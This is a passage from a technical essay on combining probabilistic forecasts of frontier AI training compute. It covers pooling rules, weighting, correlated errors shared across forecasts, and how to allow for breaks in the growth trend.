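Some rules fall between the two. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes one whose variance is lower than the pool's and, under certain assumptions, higher than the quantile average's. It recommends settling the choice by testing each application. Another approach is to pool first and correct the width afterwards. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the pool's probabilities through a further curve:

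G(x) = B(F(x))

B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with two adjustable parameters. If both equal 1, the pool stays as it is. If both equal 2, the running example's band narrows from 28.0–29.7 to 28.3–29.4. Statisticians normally estimate the parameters from past outcomes, so with only a handful of outcomes the forecaster would in effect be choosing the band's width by hand.

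Trimming doesn't require past outcomes. Exterior trimming removes the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each value before averaging, which narrows a pool whose members are too scattered. Interior trimming removes the middle ones, which widens a pool of overconfident members that agree too closely. Both are drastic with only three members. Exterior trimming leaves only the 3.2x forecast, which is also the result of taking the median of quantiles. Interior trimming leaves the other two and gives a band of 28.0 to 29.8.

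The linear pool also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on calibration. Krüger shows that, for a broad family of scoring rules, the pool's error score equals its members' average score minus a measure of their disagreement, whatever the outcome. The pool therefore never scores worse than its members do on average, and its advantage over that average grows with their disagreement. It can still score worse than the best member, but forecasters don't know in advance which member will be best.

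### Choosing the weights

Forecasters can give all members equal weight, set the weights by judgement, or estimate them from past performance. With judgement, they can use information that past scores don't contain, such as a new shortage of memory chips, but they need to check how it affects the band. Suppose a forecaster cuts the weight of the 5x forecast from a third to a fifth, and gives half to 3.2x and the rest to 2.5x. The bottom of the pool's band stays at 28.0, but the top falls from 29.7 to 29.5. The chance of exceeding 10^29.5 FLOP drops from 17% to 11%.

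The simplest way to use past performance is to give more weight to members with better scores. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, set weights in inverse proportion to each model's average error score over six recent forecasts. They describe this as a pragmatic strategy for cases with limited history. A more flexible formula is

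wᵢ = exp(−θ × sᵢ) / Σ exp(−θ × sⱼ)

where sᵢ is member i's past error score, with lower scores better. The number θ controls how strongly the weights respond. At θ = 0 all weights are equal. At θ = 5, members with scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%.

Stacking looks for the weights that would have made the pool itself perform best. A common version maximises

Σₜ log(Σ wᵢ × fᵢ(yₜ))

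where fᵢ(yₜ) is the probability density that member i gave to past outcome yₜ. This takes into account whether the members complement each other, which individual scores do not. But after a single outcome, the best solution always puts all the weight on whichever member gave that outcome the highest density. With three or four outcomes, it will often still give some members no weight at all.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

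Economists have known for decades that carefully estimated weights often perform worse than equal ones, a finding they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that when Stock and Watson compared many weighting schemes in 2004, the best were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data. It also gives Smith and Wallis's 2009 explanation that estimating the weights adds error. If the ideal weights are close to equal, that error can be larger than the improvement the ideal weights would bring.

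Estimating weights from a few past outcomes can make a combined forecast less accurate than weighting the forecasts equally. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5. The ideal weights are 61% and 39%, which give an error variance of 0.098. Equal weights give 0.103, only 5% more. If the forecaster has to estimate the two error variances from four past outcomes, the estimated weight of the better forecast will fall below 28% or above 87% one time in five. On average, the combined forecast will then have an error variance of about 0.118, 15% higher than with equal weights. Estimated weights need nearly twenty independent outcomes to do as well as equal weights. For non-overlapping four-year forecasts of training compute, that would be almost eighty years of data.

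The calculation is biased towards estimated weights because it assumes that the members' relative accuracy never changes. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that estimated weights can be further from the ideal than equal weights are, and that structural breaks probably make them even less stable. For compute, the breaks may be the larger problem. Weights based on the boom of 2015 to 2018 would have favoured the fastest extrapolation just before the compute used in the largest run almost stopped growing.

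Equal weights are not always best either. According to Krüger, it is sufficient that the members have the same expected score and that every pair is equally different on average. He thinks equal skill is a plausible default when the record is short or the members' relative performance is unstable. The second condition is doubtful in the running example, where the 3.2x and 2.5x forecasts are only 0.4 apart, while the 5x forecast is 0.8 from the first and 1.2 from the second. If two members are nearly identical, equal weights count the same idea twice.

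*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy cannot distinguish between estimated and equal weights in general settings. Two combinations of the same member models share most of their variability, and uncertainty about those models can hide even large differences caused by the weights. Past tests that found no significant difference are therefore weak evidence that weights don't matter.

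With enough data, estimated weights can outperform equal weights. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) introduces a form of stacking that accounts for uncertainty in the weights instead of choosing a single best set. It outperformed equal weights in the paper's studies, including one of US influenza forecasts. Those forecasts are made every week for many places, so they provide far more outcomes for estimating weights than a compute forecaster has.

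### Tests on epidemic forecasts

The most relevant large test comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways of combining the teams' quantiles for one to four weeks ahead. The four methods were the mean and the median, each with equal weights and with weights trained on past scores. The trained versions used the ten best teams over the previous 12 weeks and weighted them with the exponential formula above.

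Ray and colleagues developed the methods on forecasts up to April 2021, then fixed their choices and tested them on new forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022. The test covered 50 states, four horizons and about 46 weekly rounds, which gave around 9,000 forecasts each for cases and deaths, many of them closely related.

During development, training improved both the mean and the median. In the later test, it still improved forecasts of deaths but worsened forecasts of cases. Compared with the equally weighted median, the average error score for cases was worse by about 2,400 weekly cases for the trained median and about 2,000 for the trained mean. In a parallel test on up to 32 European countries, training worsened forecasts of both cases and deaths, perhaps partly because many European teams covered only a few countries, which left the trained versions with few members elsewhere.

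Ray and colleagues think training worked for deaths because some teams were consistently good at forecasting them. Deaths follow cases, so good models could anticipate a change of direction, but cases had no such leading indicator. In July 2021, only one model predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it got the best scores by a wide margin. The trained combination gave it more weight, but the model kept predicting growth as the wave faded and a few weeks later had the worst scores of all. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave.

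Limiting the weight of any one model reduced this problem. In a retrospective check, limits of 20% to 30% gave the best results for cases. The Hub adopted a 30% limit for its trained forecasts in January 2022. Earlier failures prompted the check, so it probably overstates the benefit.

The advantage of the median over the mean was more consistent. The two usually scored about the same, but the equally weighted mean occasionally did very badly when one team submitted an extreme forecast. In Europe, the mean's average score for deaths was about 670 worse than the median's. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, a 2013 paper by Hora and others, also shows in theory that the median is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

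All the combinations that Ray and colleagues tested worked on quantiles. Other studies have tested linear pools, with mixed results. An earlier version of *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* compared the rules on US influenza forecasts. The median of quantiles scored best, with coverage close to the stated level. Linear pools came second but covered far more outcomes than they should have, and the mean of quantiles came last. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* compared the CDC's median of quantiles with two linear pools and found the median the least accurate of the three, at 1.11 on the study's scale. A pool weighted by past performance was the most accurate, at 1.03, closely followed by an equally weighted pool. The equally weighted pool was the most precise.

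The forecast horizon may explain part of this conflict. Shandross and colleagues find that simple linear pools tend to be too wide for short-term forecasts. But for longer-term COVID-19 predictions, a trimmed linear pool performed best because the models were more overconfident at longer horizons.

### What carries over to training compute

Four years is a long horizon for a series with about 16 years of history, so the longer-term result is probably more relevant here. Like those long-range epidemic models, the members of a compute forecast rest on assumptions that nobody has been able to test repeatedly. This favours a linear pool over quantile averaging. A trimmed pool needs more than three members to be useful.

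The case for the median is weaker here. Epidemic forecasters had dozens of submissions each week, and some contained software errors or reacted badly to faulty data. Somebody combining three extrapolations can inspect each one and correct its mistakes. In the running example, the median of quantiles would not change if the 5x forecast moved from 10^29.5 to 10^35 FLOP. That helps if the higher figure is a typing error, but it is harmful if the figure describes a real possibility. Ray and colleagues warn against screening out extreme forecasts because sometimes only one or two models captured exponential growth correctly.

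None of the numerical settings from epidemic forecasting apply to training compute. A 12-week training window, a 30% limit on weights or a particular θ suits a problem where new outcomes arrive every week. A 30% limit is impossible with three members, since the weights must add up to 100%. Epidemic forecasters also learned within weeks roughly how many cases had occurred, whereas analysts may still disagree about a training run's compute years later.

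The failure of trained weights at turning points seems relevant because these weights are largest for whichever forecast best matched recent growth, and the main uncertainty about 2029 is whether that growth will continue. We would therefore start from an equally weighted linear pool and depart from it only for reasons a forecaster can state in advance, such as two forecasts relying on the same data.

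## Correcting for assumptions the forecasts share

The three forecasts in the running example disagree about growth, but they all start from Grok 4, rely on Epoch AI's data and assume that companies will keep investing heavily in AI. If one of those assumptions is wrong, all three could miss in the same direction. The usual rules for combining forecasts don't remove this shared error, so the forecaster has to allow for it separately.

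### What the forecasts have in common

| Shared assumption | How it could make every forecast wrong |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimates | If Epoch AI overestimates recent models, every trend fitted to them is too steep. |
| Grok 4 as the starting run | An error in its estimated compute carries over to every later date. |
| Overlapping years | Most of the data on large runs and chip sales come from one investment boom. |
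| Exponential growth | If growth slows a little each year, any constant rate based on the past will be too high. |
| Continued investment | A funding collapse would reduce spending, chip sales and training runs together. |
| Forecasters who read each other | One influential estimate can shift many published forecasts. |

The overlap extends beyond the running example. Kumar and Manning use Epoch AI's data, as do Whitfill and colleagues. Epoch AI notes that Lohn does too, so the slowdown in frontier growth he found does not independently confirm the one Epoch AI found.

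Forecasts can also share omissions. Epoch AI says its component forecast does not account for global conflicts or natural disasters, and the three extrapolations in the running example leave them out too.

*Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) studies what happens when forecasters read each other's forecasts before reporting their own. Each averages their own forecast with those they read, and a decision-maker who doesn't know who read whom averages the results. Among sparsely connected groups, the most harmful arrangement is a star, in which everyone reads the same central forecaster.

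Suppose five forecasters have independent errors. Four of them read only the fifth, who reads everyone, and each then averages their own forecast with the ones they read. The average of the revised forecasts gives the fifth forecaster's original forecast a weight of 44% instead of 20%, and it is only as accurate as an average of 3.7 independent forecasts. The gaps between the other four forecasts also shrink by half, so the group looks more certain even though its average is less accurate. Epoch AI's position in compute forecasting is close to that of the fifth forecaster.

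### Why agreement on 4x to 5x is weak evidence

Epoch AI estimates in several ways that training compute grows 4x to 5x a year. It fitted trends to notable models, the top 10 models and language models, and separately to the top models at three companies. Compute for those companies' top models grew 5x a year at OpenAI, 5x at Google DeepMind and 7x at Meta. Epoch AI argues that because the estimates agree, 4x to 5x accurately describes recent growth, and that this growth is likely to continue unless new bottlenecks or breakthroughs intervene.

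These fits use many of the same models. GPT-4 counts as a notable model, a top-10 model, a leading language model and a top OpenAI model, so an overestimate of its compute would push up all four growth rates. The agreement between the fits shows that the estimate of past growth does not depend much on which of these subsets an analyst chooses. It is much weaker evidence that growth will continue, because all the subsets cover the same period.

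The trends in chip speed, chip numbers and training time add little independent evidence to the trend in training compute. Epoch AI found that, for models where all three figures were available, the product of the three grew about as fast as training compute. But where analysts estimate compute from the hardware, they multiply those same figures, so the two growth rates could hardly differ.

Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4x to 5x a year roughly matches the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but both models were in the data used to estimate those growth rates. Using only the data available before GPT-3, Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.2x a year for all notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Forecasts based on these two rates differ by a factor of 22 after four years, so a forecaster using the same methods in mid-2020 would have found much less agreement.

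Climate scientists face the same problem. RealClimate (2018) warns that when models share an error, a result they agree on might come only from that error.

### How much correlated forecasts are worth

Suppose that each of n forecasts has an error with mean zero and variance s², and that every pair of errors has correlation r. The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of the sum consists of n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s² each. Dividing by n² gives

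variance of the average = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r] = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding forecasts shrinks the second term, (1 − r)/n, but leaves r unchanged, so the variance of the average cannot fall below r × s².

An average of independent forecasts would have variance s²/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of forecasts, which is how many independent ones would be equally accurate:

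effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five forecasts with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.8 are equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent forecasts. A thousand would be equivalent to only about 1.25, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, focusing particularly on normally distributed errors. They found that dependent sources are equivalent to fewer independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". The value of each additional source can also fall rapidly. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same ceiling of 1/r for equally correlated experts who report probabilities.

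The next table applies the formulas to forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude, as in the running example.

| Correlation r | Effective number, three forecasts | Standard deviation of their average | Effective number, twelve forecasts | Standard deviation of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.23 | 12.0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.37 | 1.3 | 0.35 |
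| 0.9 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 1.10 | 0.38 |

With a correlation of r = 0.75 between their errors, the average of the three forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with 0.23 if the errors were independent. The top of the 80% band is then about nine times the bottom, instead of four times. Adding nine more forecasts of the same kind would barely narrow the band.

### Why the spread does not reveal a shared error

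Each forecast's error has a part shared by all the forecasts and a part of its own. Subtracting one forecast from another cancels the shared part, so the spread between forecasts measures only their separate errors. If each forecast's error has standard deviation s and any two errors have correlation r, the separate errors have variance s² × (1 − r). With s = 0.4 and r = 0.75, the forecasts would typically scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2, half that of each forecast's total error.

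Jewson and Hawkins (2009) conclude in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* that the spread among a widely used set of climate models most likely understates the real uncertainty, because the models are similar and share defects. One remedy they investigate is to treat the models as correlated samples from the possible future climates. In the compute example, this would divide the observed spread by √(1 − r), which doubles it when r = 0.75.

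Neither the linear pool nor quantile averaging corrects for an assumption that all the forecasts share. Suppose a collapse in investment leaves the July 2029 record at 10^27.5 FLOP. The probability of a record that low or lower was 0.8% under the pool and 0.04% under quantile averaging. The pool's probability was higher only because the three forecasts had different growth rates. If all three had had the same median, both rules would have produced the same band as a single forecast, however doubtful the shared assumption was.

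Taking a median does not help either. If every forecast is half an order of magnitude too high, so are their mean, median and any trimmed mean. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how shared error limits averaging, using 15 language models and 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated. Errors, measured in orders of magnitude, had a correlation of about 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model, so thirty answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, whereas it would have fallen by 74% to 79% if the answers had not been biased in the same direction on each question.

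The models then saw each other's answers and revised their own. After three rounds, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but the shared error had changed by less than 1%. Compute forecasters who read each other's work could also converge without reducing their shared error, although people may bring new evidence to a discussion, which copies of one language model do not have.

In the running example, the three medians have a standard deviation of 0.61, three times what r = 0.75 and s = 0.4 would produce. Either the individual bands are far too narrow or the forecasts describe different futures. The correlation formula corrects the band obtained by averaging, but it assumes that the forecasts estimate the same quantity, so it cannot be used to justify averaging them. A high correlation strengthens the case for a linear pool because it makes such large differences harder to explain as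 noise.

### Choosing a correlation without enough outcomes

There are too few past outcomes to estimate r precisely. Suppose the true correlation between two forecasts' errors is 0.75 and a forecaster estimates it from four non-overlapping four-year periods. Nine times in ten, the estimate would fall between about −0.6 and 0.99. Narrowing that range to between 0.60 and 0.85 would take about 38 periods, or 150 years of data. The chip-sales forecast has no four-year record, because its growth rate covers only the period since 2024.

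More complicated forms of dependence are even harder to learn. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that, when experts' information can be correlated in any way, the number of past cases needed to find a nearly optimal way to combine their forecasts grows exponentially with the number of experts. If their information is independent once the outcome is known, the number of cases needed doesn't depend on how many experts there are.

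A forecaster can still set r by judgement, since r is the fraction of the error variance that the forecasts share. Suppose the forecasts share an error in the starting value, with a standard deviation of 0.29 as estimated earlier, and an error about future investment, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Each forecast also has a separate error with a standard deviation of 0.20. The shared variance is 0.29² + 0.20² = 0.124, and the total variance is 0.124 + 0.20² = 0.164, so r is 0.76 and each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.41.

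The investment error in this calculation is a guess, but the result is not very sensitive to it. For three forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.4, raising the correlation r from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the standard deviation of the average only from 0.33 to 0.39. Assuming independence would reduce it to 0.23, which is a larger error than choosing the wrong r in that range.

### Building shared errors into the forecast

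With simulation, there is no need to choose r directly. Each round draws one error for the starting value and one for investment, and adds both to all three forecasts. It then adds a separate error to each forecast and averages the results. With the standard deviations above, the average has a standard deviation of 0.37. If the starting-value and investment errors were instead drawn separately for each forecast, they would partly cancel and the standard deviation would be 0.23. The shared inputs can also affect the forecasts by different amounts. For example, a fall in investment in 2028 might reduce a spending forecast immediately but a chip-supply forecast only after a delay.

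For a linear pool, drawing the inputs jointly or separately makes no difference, because each simulated outcome comes from just one member. Every member's distribution needs to include the shared error, because pooling won't add it.

The forecaster can then add an explicit term to the combined forecast for the error that the individual forecasts share. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) uses a similar approach for climate models. It treats the individual models as variations on a representative model and adds a term for the unknown discrepancy between that model and the real climate.

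In the running example, adding a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every draw from the pool widens the 80% band from 28.0–29.7 to 27.9–29.8. The ratio of the band's top to its bottom rises from 48 to about 70, and the chance of a record at or below 10^27.5 FLOP rises from 0.8% to 2%. The change is modest because disagreement about growth already accounts for most of the pool's width. With quantile averaging, the same error raises the ratio from 11 to 19.

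The size of this error is a matter of judgement, and it should cover only what the individual forecasts leave out. The error can be asymmetric. If an investment collapse seems more likely than an equally large surprise in the other direction, the lower tail should be longer.

Near-duplicate forecasts need a different correction because they distort the weights. Suppose a forecaster pools five nearly identical fits of the 5x trend with the 3.2x and 2.5x forecasts and gives all seven equal weight. The five fits then receive 71% of the weight, and the pooled chance of exceeding 10^29.5 FLOP is 36%. Combining the five fits into one forecast before weighting lowers that chance to 17%.

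Forecasts belong in the same group when they share data or assumptions, even if their results differ. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) similarly defines models as independent if they reach their results in unique ways. Trend fits of 4.2x and 5.3x from the same database therefore belong together. The 3.2x and 2.5x forecasts are closer in value, but the case for separating them is stronger because one uses training runs and the other uses chip sales.

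### Adding different evidence

A new forecast helps most when it relies on different evidence from the others. Adding a fourth forecast with the same correlation of 0.75 only reduces the standard deviation of the average from 0.365 to 0.361. If the new forecast has a correlation of 0.4 with the others, the standard deviation falls to 0.33.

Data-centre plans are one possible source. At the capacity Epoch AI expects by January 2028 and 40% utilisation, Meta's Hyperion site could perform 1.3×10^28 operations in 100 days or 3.5×10^28 in nine months. The larger figure is only a ninth of the 5x projection for July 2029. Later sites or multi-site training could support a larger run, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

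Company disclosures and chip shipments give higher growth rates. Epoch AI based its estimate of fourfold yearly growth at OpenAI on the company's own figures for data-centre power, which rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the total computing power of the TPUs, Google's AI chips, shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. One quarter of data from one supplier is weak evidence of a trend, but the data don't depend on estimates of training runs.

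These sources still share assumptions and risks with the existing forecasts. Epoch AI converts all of them into H100-equivalents, and a forecaster has to assume what share of the chips will go to the largest run. A funding collapse could also both delay Hyperion and reduce chip orders. The correlation of 0.4 is therefore an optimistic guess.

### Do diverse methods solve the problem?

Forecasts made with different methods can still share errors. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, give an example from COVID-19 forecasting. The models in the US forecast hub included simulations of disease spread, statistical time series and neural networks, but most relied on the same counts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths. In the subset that Dudley and Eisenberg analysed, the average correlation between errors was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups, the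 average correlation within groups was 0.82.

If the errors of 28 equally good models have a correlation of 0.60, averaging the models should reduce the typical error by about 22%, only as much as averaging 1.6 independent models would. If the errors were independent, the reduction would be 81%. The hub's combined forecast had an error 24% below the median model's and only about 1% below the best model's. The 24% is close to the predicted 22% partly by luck, because the correlations are for forecasts of cases and the accuracy figures are for deaths.

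Climate models give a similar result. Pennell and Reichler compared the errors of 24 models in simulating the climate from 1979 to 1999. After removing the error pattern common to all the models, they estimated that the 24 were equivalent to about 7.5 to 9 independent models. When they left the common pattern in, one of their two methods gave only three to four. Models from the same research centre or with shared code were often especially similar, but other models shared errors too, so grouping the obvious duplicates would not have removed the overlap.

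Diversity did help in the language-model experiment, where thirty answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.1 for thirty from the same model. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to teams using only one of them. But no mixture was significantly better than a team of the most accurate model. Models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than models from different families, so a forecaster could not have used family to pick the most independent models.

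A random walk, a regression and a component model fitted to the same training runs use largely the same evidence. Replacing one of them with a forecast based on chip orders or data-centre plans is likely to help more than adding another statistical technique. All the forecasts would still depend on continued investment in AI, so the combined band would need a shared error term for uncertainty about that investment.

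## Allowing for a change in the growth rate

The random walk and all three extrapolations assume a constant growth rate for four years, but the growth rate of training compute has changed before. If growth had fallen from 5x to 2.5x a year right after Grok 4, the July 2029 record would be 1.2 orders of magnitude lower, a larger error than any other considered so far. The forecaster therefore needs to estimate how likely such a change is and how large it might be.

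### How often the trend has changed

The clearest change came around 2010, with the rise of deep learning. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 5.7 months afterwards. The growth rate therefore rose by almost half an order of magnitude per year, from about 0.17 to 0.63. The exact start of the new era is uncertain, but their results barely change if it is set at 2012.

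In late 2015, training compute jumped to a new level when large companies began to train far bigger models, starting with AlphaGo. The line fitted to record-setting models ends the earlier period at 3×10^18 FLOP and starts the next one at 4×10^21, more than a thousand times higher. The doubling time changed little, from 7.2 months to 8.5, so a forecaster who had the growth rate right would still have been wrong by three orders of magnitude. Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero reduces the jump to 2.5 orders of magnitude.

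Results from later data differ by series. The table uses the bootstrap results from Sevilla and Roldán's 2024 study for Epoch AI, *Training compute of frontier AI models*.

| Series | Best date for a kink (90% interval) | Samples in which a kink beats a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | December 2018 (November 2013 to October 2023) | 42% |
| Top 10, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 100% |
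| Top 10 language models | June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021) | 98% |
| Google DeepMind's top models | January 2018 (July 2017 to May 2021) | 100% |

For all notable models, the estimated range for the break date spans ten years, so the data contain no clear break. For Google DeepMind, the kinked trend has a much better BIC than the straight line but does slightly worse in cross-validation, so Sevilla and Roldán kept the straight line. The 2020 break marks when language models finished catching up, so it does not count as a change in the overall frontier's growth rate.

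The number of breaks since 2010 is therefore anywhere from zero to three. We would count two for the largest run, the 2015 jump and the 2018 slowdown, though these could be two stages of one event.

### From a count to a probability

If breaks arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in the next h years is e^(−λh). Nobody knows λ, so the forecaster averages over its possible values. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when there is little to go on in advance, weights each rate in proportion to 1/√λ. After k breaks in T years, the weights become proportional to λ^(k−0.5) × e^(−λT). Averaging e^(−λh) with these weights gives (T/(T+h))^(k+0.5), so

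P(at least one break) = 1 − (T/(T+h))^(k+0.5)

With T = 16 years of history since 2010 and h = 4, the results are:

| Breaks counted since 2010 | Chance of at least one in four years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 54% |

The choice of prior affects the result less than the number of breaks does. With two breaks, a prior that weights all rates equally gives 49%, and one proportional to 1/λ gives 36%.

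The choice of period matters more. Three breaks since 1952 (2010, 2015 and 2018) would give only 17%. We put little weight on that figure because the data include just 19 models from before 2010, too few to reveal any earlier break. But if the period starts in 2010, counting that year's break would inflate the rate, since analysts chose 2010 because growth changed then.

### Why the rate may not be constant

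The formula treats a break as equally likely every year. One objection is that growth of 5x a year becomes harder to sustain as training runs get more expensive. A company could raise its largest training budget from $1 million to $10 million without outside funding, but would probably need it to go from $10 billion to $100 billion. On this view, the chance of a slowdown rises every year, so estimates based on counts of past breaks are too low.

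Breaks may also have causes that cannot recur. Sevilla and Roldán suggest, though not confidently, that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed dedicated clusters. If they are right, the 2018 slowdown was the end of a one-off catch-up and is little help in estimating how often growth will slow again.

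Small breaks are missing from the count. With yearly shocks of 0.18 orders of magnitude and a break halfway through 16 years, the growth rate would have to change by about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year to be detectable at two standard errors. A fall from 5x to 3.3x a year would be just large enough. Recent breaks are even harder to detect, and Sevilla and Roldán's method excluded any date with fewer than ten models before or after it.

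Some apparent breaks also turn out to be temporary. In early 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of large-scale models had been doubling only about every ten months since late 2015. They listed a chip shortage, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets and undisclosed models as possible reasons, and warned that the slowdown might be noise. Doubling every ten months from GPT-3 would have led to about 3×10^24 FLOP by March 2023, but GPT-4, released that month, used 2×10^25.

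We would use 43% as a starting point and treat anything from 30% to 55% as reasonable. The formula doesn't give the direction or size of a break, so those need separate estimates.

### The 2022 projection and its built-in slowdown

In 2022, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla published a projection for Epoch AI built around a slowdown in the growth of training compute, which was then doubling about every six months. They assumed that the doubling time would eventually return to about 20 months, the pace before deep learning, because spending on training cannot outgrow the economy for many years. The uncertain quantity was the "reversion date", when the slower trend returns.

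To estimate it, they updated a 2018 analysis by Carey of how long falling costs and specialised chips could sustain fast growth.

| Scenario | Time for the cost of computing to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very few | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 3 | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 18 years | 0.05 |

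Each scenario has its own distribution of reversion dates around the stated time. A linear pool combines the three distributions using these weights, which are the analysts' best guesses. The average reversion date is about 2031.

The growth rate at time t is a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates:

g(t) = g_fast^w(t) × g_slow^(1−w(t))

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 × (R − 2022)²))

The weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0. According to the text, it equals one half at the reversion date R, but the printed formula, exp(−x²/2) with x = (t − 2022)/(R − 2022), gives e^(−0.5), or 0.61. Growth on that date would be 2.4x a year instead of the intended 2.1x, and in the bearish scenario w would reach one half almost a year and a half late. Changing the formula to 2^(−x²) would fix this.

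For each of 10,000 simulated paths, the computer resamples the models released since 2010 and fits a line to get the fast rate, then does the same with the older models. It takes the geometric mean of the older models' rate and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time, because a rate based only on the 19 older models would be much too uncertain given the long record of Moore's law. Finally, it draws a reversion date from the pool.

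The printed formula for a path multiplies the current growth rate by the number of years since 2022. If the simulation followed this formula literally, a slowdown in 2030 would also reduce the growth in every year since 2023. In the bearish scenario, compute would then rise by only 1.3 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2030, compared with 2.3 if each year's rate applied only to that year. The published median rises by 2.8, so the simulation almost certainly applied the rates year by year, as anyone reusing the method should.

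For 2030, the median was 10^28.67 FLOP, with a range from 10^26.71 to 10^29.47. The band extends 2.0 orders of magnitude below the median but only 0.8 above it. A path can end up high only if its resampled slope is steep or its reversion date is late. The model allows growth to slow but never to speed up, and it doesn't include jumps like the one in 2015 or the scatter of individual runs. For 2025, the band extended only 0.24 orders of magnitude above the median, and Grok 4 landed above the band.

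Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla call their numbers projections, not predictions, so it would be unfair to read the range as their full uncertainty. Their explicit distribution for the date of a change is worth keeping. A forecaster who borrows it should add a chance of faster growth and make the slowdown sudden in some paths. In their projections, growth starts to slow immediately, and in the bearish scenario it falls from 4x to 3.3x a year by 2026.

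### What economists do about breaks

Economists have worked on forecasting after breaks for decades, mostly with longer series. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann studied how much old data a forecaster should keep. Data from before a break bias the estimated growth rate, but dropping them leaves fewer observations and a noisier estimate. Keeping some of the old data can therefore improve the forecast even when the break is real.

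For the random walk with drift, the trade-off is easy to work out. Say growth changed by δ orders of magnitude a year, with u years of data before the break and v years after it. Using only the later years gives an estimate with variance K²/v, where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Using all the years cuts the variance to K²/(u + v) but adds a bias of δ × u/(u + v). Comparing the expected squared errors, the full period is better if

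|δ| < K × √(1/u + 1/v)

For a break in 2018, with eight years on each side and K = 0.18, the right-hand side is 0.09. Frontier growth was 6.9x a year in the data from before GPT-3 and 4.2x a year after 2018, a change of 0.22 in log10 units. This is larger than 0.09, so the older years should be dropped.

For a possible break in July 2025, with 15.5 years before it and 1.4 after, the limit is 0.16 if K is 0.18 and 0.27 if K is 0.31. A fall from 5x to 3.2x a year is a change of 0.19, which lies between these limits. Whether to discard everything before Grok 4 therefore depends on K, which nobody knows well, and on δ, which the forecaster is trying to estimate.

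Michael Clements and David Hendry attribute bad failures in economic forecasting mainly to shifts in the level around which a series moves. After such a shift, a model whose forecasts return to the old level keeps missing in the same direction. Their remedies include starting from the latest observation and forecasting changes instead of levels, which adds noise but lets forecasts recover quickly after a shift. After the jump of 2015, a regression line fitted to earlier records would have stayed a thousand times too low, while a random walk would have been wrong once and then continued from the new level.

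The same idea applied to growth rates means assuming that next year's growth will equal last year's. With K = 0.18, using one year of data instead of 15 raises the standard deviation of a four-year forecast from 0.41 to 0.80 orders of magnitude. If growth dropped from 5x to 2.5x per year exactly a year ago, the 15-year average would put the forecast 1.12 orders of magnitude too high. Relying on the last year alone therefore gives a lower expected squared error only if the chance of such a drop exceeds 39%. With K = 0.31, it gives a higher expected squared error even if the drop were certain.

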